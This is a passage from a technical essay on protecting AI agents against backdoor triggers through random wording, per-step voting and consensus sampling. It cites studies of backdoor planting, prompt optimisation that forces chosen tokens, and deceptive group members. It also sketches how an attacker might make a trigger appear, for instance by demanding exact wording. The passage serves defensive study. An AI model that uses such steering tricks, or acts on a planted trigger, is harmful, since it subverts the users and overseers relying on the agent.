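The example also assumed that a copy chooses evenly among its wordings. Current evidence suggests that a language model would not do this on its own. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. It gave heads for a fair coin flip 85% of the time. When it had to choose evenly among five options, it gave the same answer in 94% of calls. Five other model families also produced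 some numbers disproportionately often.

If all three word choices were as lopsided as that five-way choice, and the model favoured the trigger's own words, the phrase would appear 84% of the time instead of 1 time in 60. If the model favoured other words, the trigger would almost never appear, but an attacker might be able to change which words it favours. Jang and colleagues found that changing the requested odds for two answers from 70/30 to 30/70 switched the model from nearly always giving one to nearly always giving the other. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 most often instead.

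Picking a number on request is artificial, and a model might vary more when it writes ordinary text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this variation with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It compared Llama models before and after alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Tuning cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. This is a drop from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. At the lower rate, a model would need about 76 tokens to build up 20 bits, compared with six at the higher rate, and a trigger phrase is much shorter than 76 tokens. The branching factor usually fell further as an answer went on. It is also only an average, whereas the bound depends on the single most likely phrase.

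Using several different models might not help much either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often produce the same phrases word for word, even for open-ended requests, and that answers still overlapped when a request was paraphrased. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. An attacker could therefore test an attack on one model before using it on another.

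The strength of that evidence is in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined its best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. It found one dominant image and a long tail of distinct rarer ones, where the original work had reported two clusters. It also found that changing the prompt reliably increases diversity. These findings are encouraging for creative writing, but a dominant choice with a long tail is bad for the defence. If a copy uses its most common wording 60% of the time, that choice contributes less than one bit, however many rare alternatives make up the rest.

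#### Letting a program make the choice

A practical remedy is to have an ordinary program make the random choice instead of the model. Jang and colleagues found that models could describe a distribution very well even though they could not draw from it. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible, the average error was 0.03 when the model stated the probabilities and at least 0.43 when it picked one answer at a time. A copy could therefore list the ways to say "playing", and the program could pick one with a secure random number generator. That copy would see several synonyms for one word and none of the rest of the phrase.

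In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) still had the model make the choice, but told it to write a random string first and then calculate its answer from the string, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder. For a choice among three options, this reduced GPT-4o's deviation from the requested probabilities by 88%. Jang and colleagues did not get this improvement when they walked the same model through a sampling procedure, because the random number it produced was skewed. A long string probably works better because the biases of its many characters partly cancel in the sum, which Misaki and Akiba proved happens if the characters are independent and not too skewed. For security, an outside generator still seems preferable, since a model that writes its own random string may have just read text from the attacker.

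#### How well can an attacker steer a model?

Even with a good source of randomness, the defence fails if an attacker can reliably push a copy towards particular words. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. Prompts of at most ten tokens succeeded at least 85% of the time for any of the 75 tokens that were already most likely. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. The models are now old, but this is clear evidence against assuming that a phrase is hard to force just because it is normally rare.

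Ordinary prompting is much less dependable. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts could give a model's output any desired value of some property, whatever the earlier conversation. They found control "surprisingly fragile" and very dependent on the model and the task. But they sampled prompts from a distribution instead of searching for the most effective one, so their result applies more to normal users than to attackers.

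Both works tested models that read the prompt directly. In meta-execution, most copies see the attacker's text only after other copies have interpreted and rephrased it, which may destroy a carefully optimised string of tokens. The copies would still have to pass on a fact or a topic to do the task, so an attacker would probably need a trigger that depends on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

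### Text that has to be exact

Some tasks require exact wording. A user may ask the agent to reproduce a quotation exactly or repeat a sentence. The words "not playing solitaire" could be a password, or the name of a file or a band. In code, changing a function's name breaks every other program that calls it. In these cases, each of the three probabilities in the example becomes 1, and if the copies write the text themselves, the induced probability approaches 1.

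Partial constraints have a milder effect. If "solitaire" is a product name that the copies must keep, the trigger appears in 1 expression out of 20. Over 100 repetitions, the chance that it appears at least once is 99.4%.

The induced probability is a maximum over messages, so a single task that requires exact text is enough to raise it to nearly one for the whole agent, however freely the agent words everything else. The attacker will choose that task. An attacker can also try to turn an ordinary task into an exact one by adding an instruction such as "use the sender's precise words in your summary".

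The remedy is to transfer the text without reading it. In meta-execution, a copy can reply "save {t} in the user's notes", where {t} points to the sentence, and a simple program can then transfer the characters. FIDES does much the same when its planner sends a summary it has seen only as a name. A program could also replace each name or password with a random label before the copies start work and restore the original at the end. A program can also check whether two passages are identical, which is enough to answer many questions about whether a quotation is accurate.

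This works as long as the task doesn't require anyone to understand the exact text. Proofreading does require that, but each copy could check just two neighbouring words, so that one sees "not playing" and another sees "playing solitaire". Checking a contract's wording for loopholes is harder to divide, because the answer may depend on how a whole clause reads. The designers then have to either let a copy read the clause or decline the work.

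Exact copying also leaves the phrase in the agent's output, such as its notes. If the agent or another agent later reads them, the phrase becomes part of a new input, and whichever agent reads them needs the same protection.

### Half a phrase that makes the agent imagine the rest

In Christiano's harder case, the agent fails as soon as it thinks of the phrase. A copy that reads "not playing" may think of "solitaire" before it sees the next word, or when the next word is "patience".

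With the assumed numbers, a copy writes "not playing" with probability 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If everyone who reads those two words immediately thinks of solitaire, the third choice gives no protection, and the risk per expression is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 60. If a reader thinks of solitaire only a third of the time, regardless of which word comes next, the risk is 1/20 × (1 − 2/3 × 2/3), or 1 in 36. The chance of failure over 100 repetitions is then 94%, compared with 81% when only the written phrase does harm.

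The attacker can influence how often a reader thinks of the missing word. Few people who see "not playing" on its own would think of solitaire, but many might after reading several paragraphs about card games. Meta-execution can withhold that context from the copy.

Whether randomness helps depends on whether "thinking" means the reasoning a language model writes out or the calculation behind each token. The model draws each token of its written reasoning at random, so it may write "solitaire" in one run and not in another, and voting across runs can correct the occasional failure. But before each draw, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this calculation is essentially the same each time it reads the same text. If the failure arises in the calculation, a model that fails on "not playing" will fail in every run in which it reads those words, and only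 varying the text it reads can prevent the failure.

The defender can account for this by counting every text that makes the agent recall the phrase as a trigger too. If there are K such texts, the bound becomes N × K × 2⁻ʰ, so with a thousand of them the defender needs about ten more bits of randomness to keep the same bound. That is practical if the agent recalls the phrase only in a few specific contexts. But if almost any mention of leisure would make the agent recall it, K is so large that no realistic amount of random wording would be enough.

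## How does repetition drive the remaining risk toward zero?

Random wording makes a trigger appear in some runs and not in others, and voting can then correct the runs that fail. Suppose the agent fails with probability q in each run. The defender can run it three times on the same input, with fresh random choices each time, and accept the answer that at least two runs give. If the runs fail independently, all three fail with probability q³. Exactly two fail with probability 3q²(1 − q), because any one of the three could be the run that works. The vote therefore fails with probability

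3q²(1 − q) + q³

For q = 1%, this is about 0.03%, so three times the work makes failure more than thirty times rarer.

A larger odd number of runs, n, does better still. Each run either fails or works, so there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and failures are in the majority in exactly half of them. When q is below one half, each of those patterns has a probability of at most (√(q(1 − q)))ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives

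chance that the vote fails ≤ ½ × (2√(q(1 − q)))ⁿ

The quantity raised to the power n is less than one, so the bound falls exponentially as the defender adds runs. If an agent fails in 10% of runs, that quantity is 0.6, so each extra run cuts the bound by 40%.

| Chance that one run fails | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.03% |
| 33.3% | 26% | 21% | 12% |
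| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 66.7% | 74% | 79% | 88% |

If an agent fails in exactly half of its runs, taking a majority vote across runs does not change its chance of failure. Above half, voting makes failure more likely, and just below half, the chance of failure falls slowly as runs are added. An agent that fails in a third of its runs still fails 12% of the time after a vote of eleven, so random wording has to make the trigger fairly rare before a small number of runs is enough.

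### When more votes make things worse

The threshold is exactly one half only if all the failed runs give the same wrong answer. In general, a large vote returns whichever answer is most common. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K independent votes return the most common of A possible answers with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2), where γ is that answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. If an agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong ones 10% of the time, then γ is 0.3, and a vote over 200 runs is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, even though most runs fail. A defender should not count on this, because a planted trigger usually causes one particular bad action, such as the malicious command in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when a wrong answer is more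 likely than the right one, the right one's chance of winning goes to zero as the number of votes grows.

This happens often on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small language models 198 graduate-level science questions, drew 64 answers to each, and compared a vote among them with a single answer. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, by 47 percentage points in the worst case. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions, so the average alone does not reveal the harm.

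Average performance is the wrong measure of a defence against triggers, because the attacker chooses the question. Bahuguna tested whether a defender could identify reliable votes by how strongly the copies agreed, and the method failed. On the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, which was lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least. These are small models working near the limit of their ability, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger ones. But a trigger that works in nearly every run would also make the copies agree almost unanimously on a bad answer.

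### Voting at every step

In the assumed example about Anna, a copy writes "not playing solitaire" with probability 1/60 each time it expresses the idea, which it does 100 times in a run. The trigger then appears in 81% of runs. That rate is above one half, so a vote among three complete runs fails about 91% of the time.

The defender can instead hold a vote at each of the 100 steps. Three copies do the step, the program keeps the majority's answer, and the next step starts from that answer. Each vote fails with probability

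3 × (1/60)² × (59/60) + (1/60)³ ≈ 0.082%

Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 7.9%. With five copies per step it is about 0.45%.

| Copies | Vote once, at the end | Vote at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 91% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.45% |
| 7 | 97% | 0.026% |

Apart from counting the votes, both columns take the same amount of computation, because three copies run 300 steps in total either way. But voting at every step catches failures while their probability is still low. Voting every ten steps gives a result in between. A stretch of ten steps fails 15% of the time, a vote of three reduces this to 6.4%, and over ten stretches the chance of failure is 49%.

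Voting at the end does work if each run keeps one wording throughout, because the trigger then appears in only 1 run out of 60. A vote of three complete runs fails about 0.08% of the time, less often than voting at every step with three copies, as long as the attacker can't discover a run's wording.

Step-by-step voting needs answers that a program can compare. Copies that vary their wording at random will rarely write identical replies, so the program has to compare the decisions in the replies, such as yes or no. The arithmetic also assumes that a copy that writes the trigger goes wrong immediately and loses the vote. If a copy writes "not playing solitaire" and still gives the right answer, it can be in the majority, and its text may then pass the phrase to the next copy. The program can prevent this by passing on only the decision, in a fixed form.

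### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used voting at every step on a much longer task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

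A language model working alone could not get close to solving a million-move puzzle, because errors accumulate. At one error per thousand moves, the solution would contain about a thousand errors. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that the reasoning models in an earlier Apple study failed completely beyond about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

MAKER uses a new copy of the model for each move. The copy's prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that does not involve that disk. The copy outputs its move and the resulting position. Its prompt contains nothing else from the solution, so a long history cannot cause errors.

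#### The voting rule

Instead of fixing the number of votes, MAKER keeps asking new copies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues analysed the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to a single rival. If each vote is wrong with probability q, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))ᵏ)

The formula comes from pairing up sequences of votes. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. Since the original has k more right votes than wrong ones, the new sequence is less likely by a factor of (q/(1 − q))ᵏ. That factor is the same for every pair, so it gives the odds against the wrong answer winning.

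For a task of s steps, the chance of no errors is this probability raised to the power s. The lead needed for a given overall reliability grows with the logarithm of s. At one error per thousand votes, a lead of two would give a million-step run a 35% chance of having no errors, and a lead of three would give it a 99.9% chance. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four for the same 99.9% chance.

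In the solitaire example, the same rule with k = 3 and q = 1/60 would reduce the chance of a failure over 100 steps to about 0.05%, compared with 7.9% for a fixed vote of three. It would take only about 3.1 votes per step on average, because nearly every step ends with three identical votes and the program collects more only when the copies disagree.

#### What it cost and how it went

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a random sample of moves to estimate the cost of the full run. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Its error rate on answers of ordinary length was on the order of one in a thousand, comparable to that of more advanced reasoning models, and it saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models. They aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect solution, which required k = 3. With at least three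 answers for each move, the run took more than 3.1 million calls to the model and finished without errors.

The expected amount of computation is roughly proportional to s × k/(1 − 2q), so it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. But it rises steeply if each copy has to make many moves before a vote. If two copies make 10,000 moves each, their votes count together only if they agree on all 10,000. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the paper's formula implies that this arrangement takes about 15,000 times as much computation as voting on every move. Voting at the end failed in the solitaire example for the same reason.

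MAKER also discards suspect answers, those that are too long or badly formatted, before they count as votes. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. The error rate rose sharply in answers longer than about 700 tokens, reaching roughly 10%, so the team set a limit of 750. In one very long answer, the model made an early mistake about which disks it could move, then went back and forth until it ran out of space. An earlier version of the program tried to repair badly formatted answers, but the final version discarded them and asked again.

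Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move had been equally difficult, there should have been one or two such moves in the entire run. With a generous length limit and the repairing program, there would have been many more. Some positions were harder for the model than others.

The worst case was move 10,241, which needed 18 votes. Several copies of the model read the third peg from the wrong end, mistook its top disk for number 14 instead of number 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. The right answer won, but nothing about the position explained why it was so difficult. The position resembles a mild found trigger, an innocent-looking input on which the model fails far more often than usual. If the model had given that wrong answer in 60% of its replies and the right one in the rest,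 the voting rule would have accepted the wrong move about 77% of the time.

MAKER faced no attacker. An attacker would look for positions like move 10,241 and try to make every step resemble them, and the average error rate would then be of little use for choosing k. The puzzle also suited the method because each move has exactly one right answer, the instructions included the strategy, and a position made up of numbers leaves no room for a hidden phrase. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the model's ability to carry out a plan, not to devise one.

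They did try a more open task in a preliminary experiment, in which some copies proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems and others voted on which proposal to use. The system always solved five-digit multiplications once the required number of votes was high enough, and it solved 95% of six-digit ones. The voting copies had to judge different proposals, which is closer to the problem Christiano was trying to solve.

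### Decisions without a single right answer

Ordinary fault-tolerant computing runs a calculation three times and takes the majority result, which works because the correct runs all agree. Self-correcting programs also rely on each question having a single correct answer. An agent deciding how to reply to an email has many acceptable options, so three good copies may propose three different replies, with no majority among them.

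Christiano proposed an approval vote for this case. Three copies discuss the decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the program picks at random among those with the most approvals. He assumed that each copy has a small chance ε of working against the user on every input, and otherwise works for the user on every input. Two bad copies can outvote a good one, but this happens only about 3ε² of the time. Having one bad copy is much more likely, at about 3ε, and picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, so the group would fail with probability about ε, just like a single copy. To do better, good copies must recognise good proposals more often than chance.

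Suppose two good copies approve each other's proposals as well as their own, while a bad copy approves only its own. If neither good copy is fooled by the bad proposal, the good proposals each beat it by two approvals to one. If one is fooled, all three proposals tie. If both are fooled, the bad proposal wins by three to two, because the bad copy doesn't approve the others. When each good copy has a 10% chance of being fooled, the bad proposal wins 7% of these votes. If ε is 1%, the group fails about 0.24% of the time, roughly a quarter as often as one copy, but a majority vote on a question with one right answer would fail only 0.03% of the time. If each good copy has more than about a 41% chance of being fooled, the approval vote is worse than picking a proposal at random.

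Christiano needed this improvement because combining copies to make a more capable agent also makes it less reliable. If ten copies each do part of a task and any one can ruin it, a 1% risk becomes nearly 10%. Suppose each round multiplies the risk by ten and then applies a majority vote of three. A 1% risk rises to 10% and then falls only to 2.8%, which is worse than at the start, but a 0.1% risk rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. Repeating the round reduces the risk only if the starting risk is below about one in three hundred. Christiano thought that in practice a vote would more likely divide the risk by some constant than square it, in which case the outcome depends on the size of that constant.

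#### What the vote requires

The copies must be able to agree on a good answer. Christiano's example was a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If copies with good answers can't agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the others, and the risk can never fall below 1%.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that is much more intelligent than the other two can propose something whose flaws they can't see. Even if it can't win with an obviously bad proposal, it can steer the choice between the two honest proposals towards the one more likely to go wrong. Copies of the same model should normally meet this condition, although a planted trigger could in principle also change how persuasively a copy argues.

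Voting is also harder when a task requires a sequence of decisions, because each copy may have its own long-term plan. After the first vote, only the winner can continue its plan, so the others cannot take over if it fails later. Christiano therefore wanted the copies to build a consensus state, a shared plan or set of notes that any of them could use. In MAKER this was trivial, since the next copy needed only the position of the disks. For an agent negotiating a contract, the copies would have to agree on what the other side seems to want and which concessions to keep in reserve.

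Discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the decision. Christiano was unsure whether the group could make up for this loss. The resulting agent may be more reliable but less capable, and later rounds would have to recover the lost capability.

#### Agreement without identical answers

A newer method measures agreement without any discussion. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider several models, some of which may be unsafe, and assume that a program can calculate how likely each model was to produce any given answer. The program picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then looks up the probability that each of the k models gives that answer, and accepts with a probability equal to

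(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k)

where s is the number of models that the defender expects to be safe. If the program rejects the answer, it tries again, up to R times, and then declines to answer. An answer that only one model would have given therefore has little chance of getting through.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when the method is allowed R attempts, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the others do. The proof doesn't require anyone to define "unsafe" or to know which models are safe. However, the method may decline to answer when the safe models rarely agree. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe models' answers, it declines at most 0.9ᴿ of the time. Allowing 44 attempts lowers this limit to 1%, but raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe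 models' average.

In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in each image it produced. Choosing a source at random would have released a number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, and with four attempts it always produced an image. The test was deliberately easy, because the unsafe source gave its own images a probability of one and the other sources could not have produced them.

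This method suits a defence based on random wording better than a simple vote does, because two copies can phrase a reply differently and still count as agreeing, provided each could have written the other's version. But the overlap between language models can shrink exponentially as answers get longer, so the method is most practical for short or tightly specified answers. It also cannot make the group safer than its safe members, so the risk in Christiano's example would stay at 1%. And if three copies of the same model read the same text, they all assign the same probability to any given answer, so the program would always accept the first answer, even if a trigger had affected it.

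### Failures that copies share

All these calculations assume that copies fail independently. For one model and a fixed input, fresh randomness makes the runs independent, but q can vary greatly between inputs, and it is 1 for an input that makes every copy fail.

Suppose that one in ten of the failures in the solitaire example comes from steps on which all the copies fail, while the overall rate stays at 1/60. Voting among three copies at every step then leaves a 21% chance of failure over 100 steps, compared with 7.9% if the copies fail independently. With five copies, the chance is 16% rather than 0.45%. Adding more copies cannot bring the risk below 15%, which is the chance of meeting at least one step on which they all fail.

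A small trial can easily miss rare positions that are unusually difficult. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves and found no move that went wrong both times. This showed that most errors were not shared between the two tests. But at one error per thousand moves, each test would contain only about ten errors, too few to reveal a problem affecting a handful of positions in a million.

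#### Do different models fail together?

Using different models does not fully solve the problem, because their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several sets of questions, with up to 349 models per set, and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Models from the same company or with the same architecture did so more often. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so choosing the best models for a vote can make their errors less independent.

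Newer studies found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. All four were wrong on six of them. Two of the Claude models shared wrong answers with GPT-4.1 significantly more often than chance would explain, and both companies' models tended to be confident in those answers. The evidence was weaker for the third and strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, but it rested on only 12 shared errors.

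Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that the correlation between each pair of models' errors, which researchers usually measure, can be misleading. Suppose three copies each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently. If the third copy fails exactly when the first two have the same outcome, all three fail together 25% of the time, and a majority vote also fails 25% of the time. If the third fails exactly when the first two have different outcomes, the three never all fail together, but a majority vote fails 75% of the time. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

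Chen therefore measured how often all the models are wrong at once, a rate called β. No method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models from 21 providers missed the same 17, which makes β 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. On programming tasks, β was 7.9%. A majority vote can do much worse than this ceiling, since it goes wrong whenever most of the models share an error.

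These measurements used difficult exam questions, not triggers. Unrelated models can fail the same hard question, but a planted trigger works only on models that somebody has poisoned. Kalai and colleagues say that to defeat their method with three models, two of which are expected to be safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two. They are less optimistic about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because some work on many models. Found triggers probably fall between planted triggers and jailbreaks in how widely they are shared. A glitch token depends on a particular tokenizer and training set, but models that share both may share the token too.

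Meta-execution, as Christiano described it, uses copies of one agent, so it gets none of this protection. It has to rely on random wording to give the copies different text.

#### When a failed copy can talk to the others

Copies that start out independent can lose that independence, because one that has failed may persuade or corrupt the others. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied groups of language models that build on each other's answers, and instructed some members to give misleading answers. They tested groups of six models with as few as one deceptive member, and found "critical vulnerabilities".

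In the solitaire example, even a little contagion between copies raises the risk sharply. With three copies at a step, the chance that at least one fails is 4.9%. If a failed copy always corrupted the others, the group would fail nearly three times as often as a single copy. If it corrupted another copy in just 5% of cases, the risk over 100 steps would rise from 7.9% to about 28%. At about a third of cases, the vote would be no better than using a single copy.

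MAKER largely avoids this. Copies working on the same move never see each other's answers, and the winner passes on only its move and the new position of the disks. The program rejects any position that does not list each of the 20 disks exactly once, so a copy that had gone wrong could at worst pass on a wrong position. Christiano's approval vote can't be nearly as strict, because its copies have to discuss their proposals to agree on one. Limiting what they can say to each other would make a corrupted copy less dangerous, but would also make it harder for the good copies to recognise each other's proposals as good.

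## Is there a setting where the defence is proved to work?

Computer scientists have proved that defences of this kind work for tasks simpler than working with language. One protects ordinary web servers, and another removes planted triggers from certain machine learning models without finding them. Random wording and voting protect an agent only if the trigger is rare enough in each run, and nobody has proved this for agents that work with language.

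### Secret keys for hash tables

Many programs store strings in a hash table to find them quickly later. A hash function turns each string into a number, which determines which of many lists the string goes into. If the strings spread out evenly, every list stays short. If they all go into the same list, the program searches that whole list whenever it adds another string, so the total work grows with the square of the number of strings.

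This almost never happens by chance. With 1,000 lists, ten random strings all land in the same one with probability (1/1000)⁹, or 10⁻²⁷. But an attacker who knows the hash function can calculate colliding strings in advance. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, did this for the programming language Perl. In half an hour of computer time, they found 46 eight-letter strings that returned the hash function to its starting state. Joining any three of these also returned it to that state, which gave them 46³, or about 97,000, colliding strings. Perl 5.6.1 took nearly two hours (6,506 seconds) to store 90,000 such strings. Perl 5.8.0, which used a different hash function, stored the same strings in under two seconds.

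The strings were a trigger for one version of Perl and harmless to the other, so choosing the hash function at random can protect a program. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which a secret random key selects one function from a large family. Any two different strings collide under only a tiny fraction of the keys, so an attacker who does not know the key has only a tiny chance of making a given pair collide, whatever strings they send. Christiano's defence needs the same kind of limit on the induced probability.

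Many programs kept their fixed hash functions. In late 2011, two researchers showed that 500 kilobytes of carefully chosen data could keep a PHP web server busy for a minute (Aumasson and Bernstein, 2012, *SipHash*).

The guarantee also holds only while the key is secret. Anyone who learns the key faces a fixed, known function again and can calculate collisions as before. Aumasson and Bernstein pointed out that a key can leak through ordinary use, because looking up a string takes slightly longer when it shares a list with another one. By timing lookups, an attacker can find a string that collides with a known string. The functions that Crosby and Wallach recommended multiply each part of a string by a secret number and add up the results, so one collision gives many more, and a moderate number of guesses reveals enough of the key to calculate collisions at will. The hash function in the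 version of Python released in April 2012 was worse, because two of its outputs were enough to recover the whole 128-bit key.

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash so that seeing its results for some strings does not help anyone predict its result for another. An attacker can still find colliding strings by trial and error, but finding n of them takes about n² attempts if the table has about n lists. A thousand colliding strings would therefore take about a million attempts.

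In a hash table, it doesn't matter which list a string goes into, so every key is as good as any other and the program can replace the whole hash function each time it starts. But a learned agent's behaviour comes from its training, and its owners cannot swap it for a random alternative that works equally well. The trigger therefore stays the same, and the defender has to randomise the questions instead.

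### Programs that correct themselves

For some mathematical functions, a defender can do this perfectly. A function has a random self-reduction if you can calculate its value at any input from its values at several other inputs, each completely random on its own. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld used this property to build self-correcting programs, which turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is very likely to be right on any given input.

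Suppose a program P should multiply a number from 0 to 999 by 37 and keep the last three digits. It does this correctly for 950 of the 1,000 inputs, but an attacker has corrupted the other 50, including 123. A user who needs the answer for 123 should not ask for it directly. Instead, the user draws a random number r from 0 to 999, asks P about 123 + r and about r (dropping any thousands), and subtracts the second answer from the first. This works because the function is linear:

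f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

If r is 512, the two questions are 635 and 512. The correct answers are 495 and 944. Subtracting gives 495 − 944 = −449, and adding 1,000 gives 551, which matches the last three digits of 37 × 123 = 4,551.

Since r is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers, so is 123 + r. Each question therefore has a 5% chance of hitting a corrupted input, and the chance that at least one does is at most 10%. A majority vote over 15 runs, each with a new r, goes wrong about 3 times in 100,000. The risk per run stays at or below 10% even if the attacker chooses x and all 50 corrupted inputs, and knows exactly how the method works. Sending the trigger doesn't help the attacker, because for any x, the chance of hitting a corrupted input is at most twice the share of inputs that are corrupted.

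The proof requires that the subtraction be reliable and r be unpredictable. P must also answer each question without remembering the other, because anyone who sees both 635 and 512 can subtract them and recover 123. Christiano's copies do not remember earlier exchanges for a similar reason. The share of corrupted inputs must also be below 25%, or the 10% bound rises to 50% or more and voting may not help. The user can check this share beforehand. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld paired each corrector with a test that a program must pass first.

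Erata, Chiu and colleagues (2024) used the same method against physical attacks in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks*. They applied it to encryption code on devices where an attacker can disturb the voltage to cause errors or measure power use to learn secrets. They replaced basic operations, such as multiplication, with randomised versions and took a majority vote of the results. The randomisation also reduced the information leaking through power use by two orders of magnitude, because the device never worked on the secret values directly.

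#### Which functions have this property?

The defence is proved to work for polynomials when the arithmetic wraps around as in the example. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 questions, and the method tolerates fewer corrupted inputs as the number of questions grows. A polynomial of degree 10 needs 11 questions, so by the same simple bound the corrupted share of inputs must stay below about 4.5%.

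For most other functions, someone has to find a suitable formula, and for forty years experts did this by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024) automated the search in *Learning Randomized Reductions*. With help from language models that suggested new kinds of question, they found formulas for 64 of 80 functions, including the first known formula for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in neural networks. All 80 were mathematical functions, for which a program can check a proposed formula.

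Self-correction seems to depend on this property. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik noted in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility* (1994) that every self-corrector known at the time used some form of it, although nobody had proved that every self-corrector must.

### Removing a planted trigger without finding it

Some planted triggers are provably hard to find, so a defender cannot always delete them and may still need random behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed how to plant triggers that no efficient test can detect, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that when the defender can inspect the model's parameters, this result covers only single-layer networks with random weights from a known distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in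 Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to plant triggers in deep networks that even a defender with unlimited computing power cannot detect.

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has fewer ways to hide a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the attacker can teach a model this rule through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way. In tests on four language models, a rule based on one secret position in the input could be both planted and recovered, while a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem could be neither planted nor recovered. However, this defender needs examples that set off the trigger, which Christiano's defender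 does not have. Recovering the rule also doesn't by itself remove the bad behaviour.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proposed removing planted triggers without looking for them. They compared this to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a tax authority that buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is accurate on average, but the seller has rigged it to approve any return with a small, secret change to the address, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street".

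#### What counts as removal

Goldwasser and colleagues define a clean source of models, such as those the authority would train itself. A defence is secure if it gives essentially the same answers as a model from the clean source, whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. It may still make occasional mistakes, as an honestly trained model does, but the attacker cannot choose where they occur.

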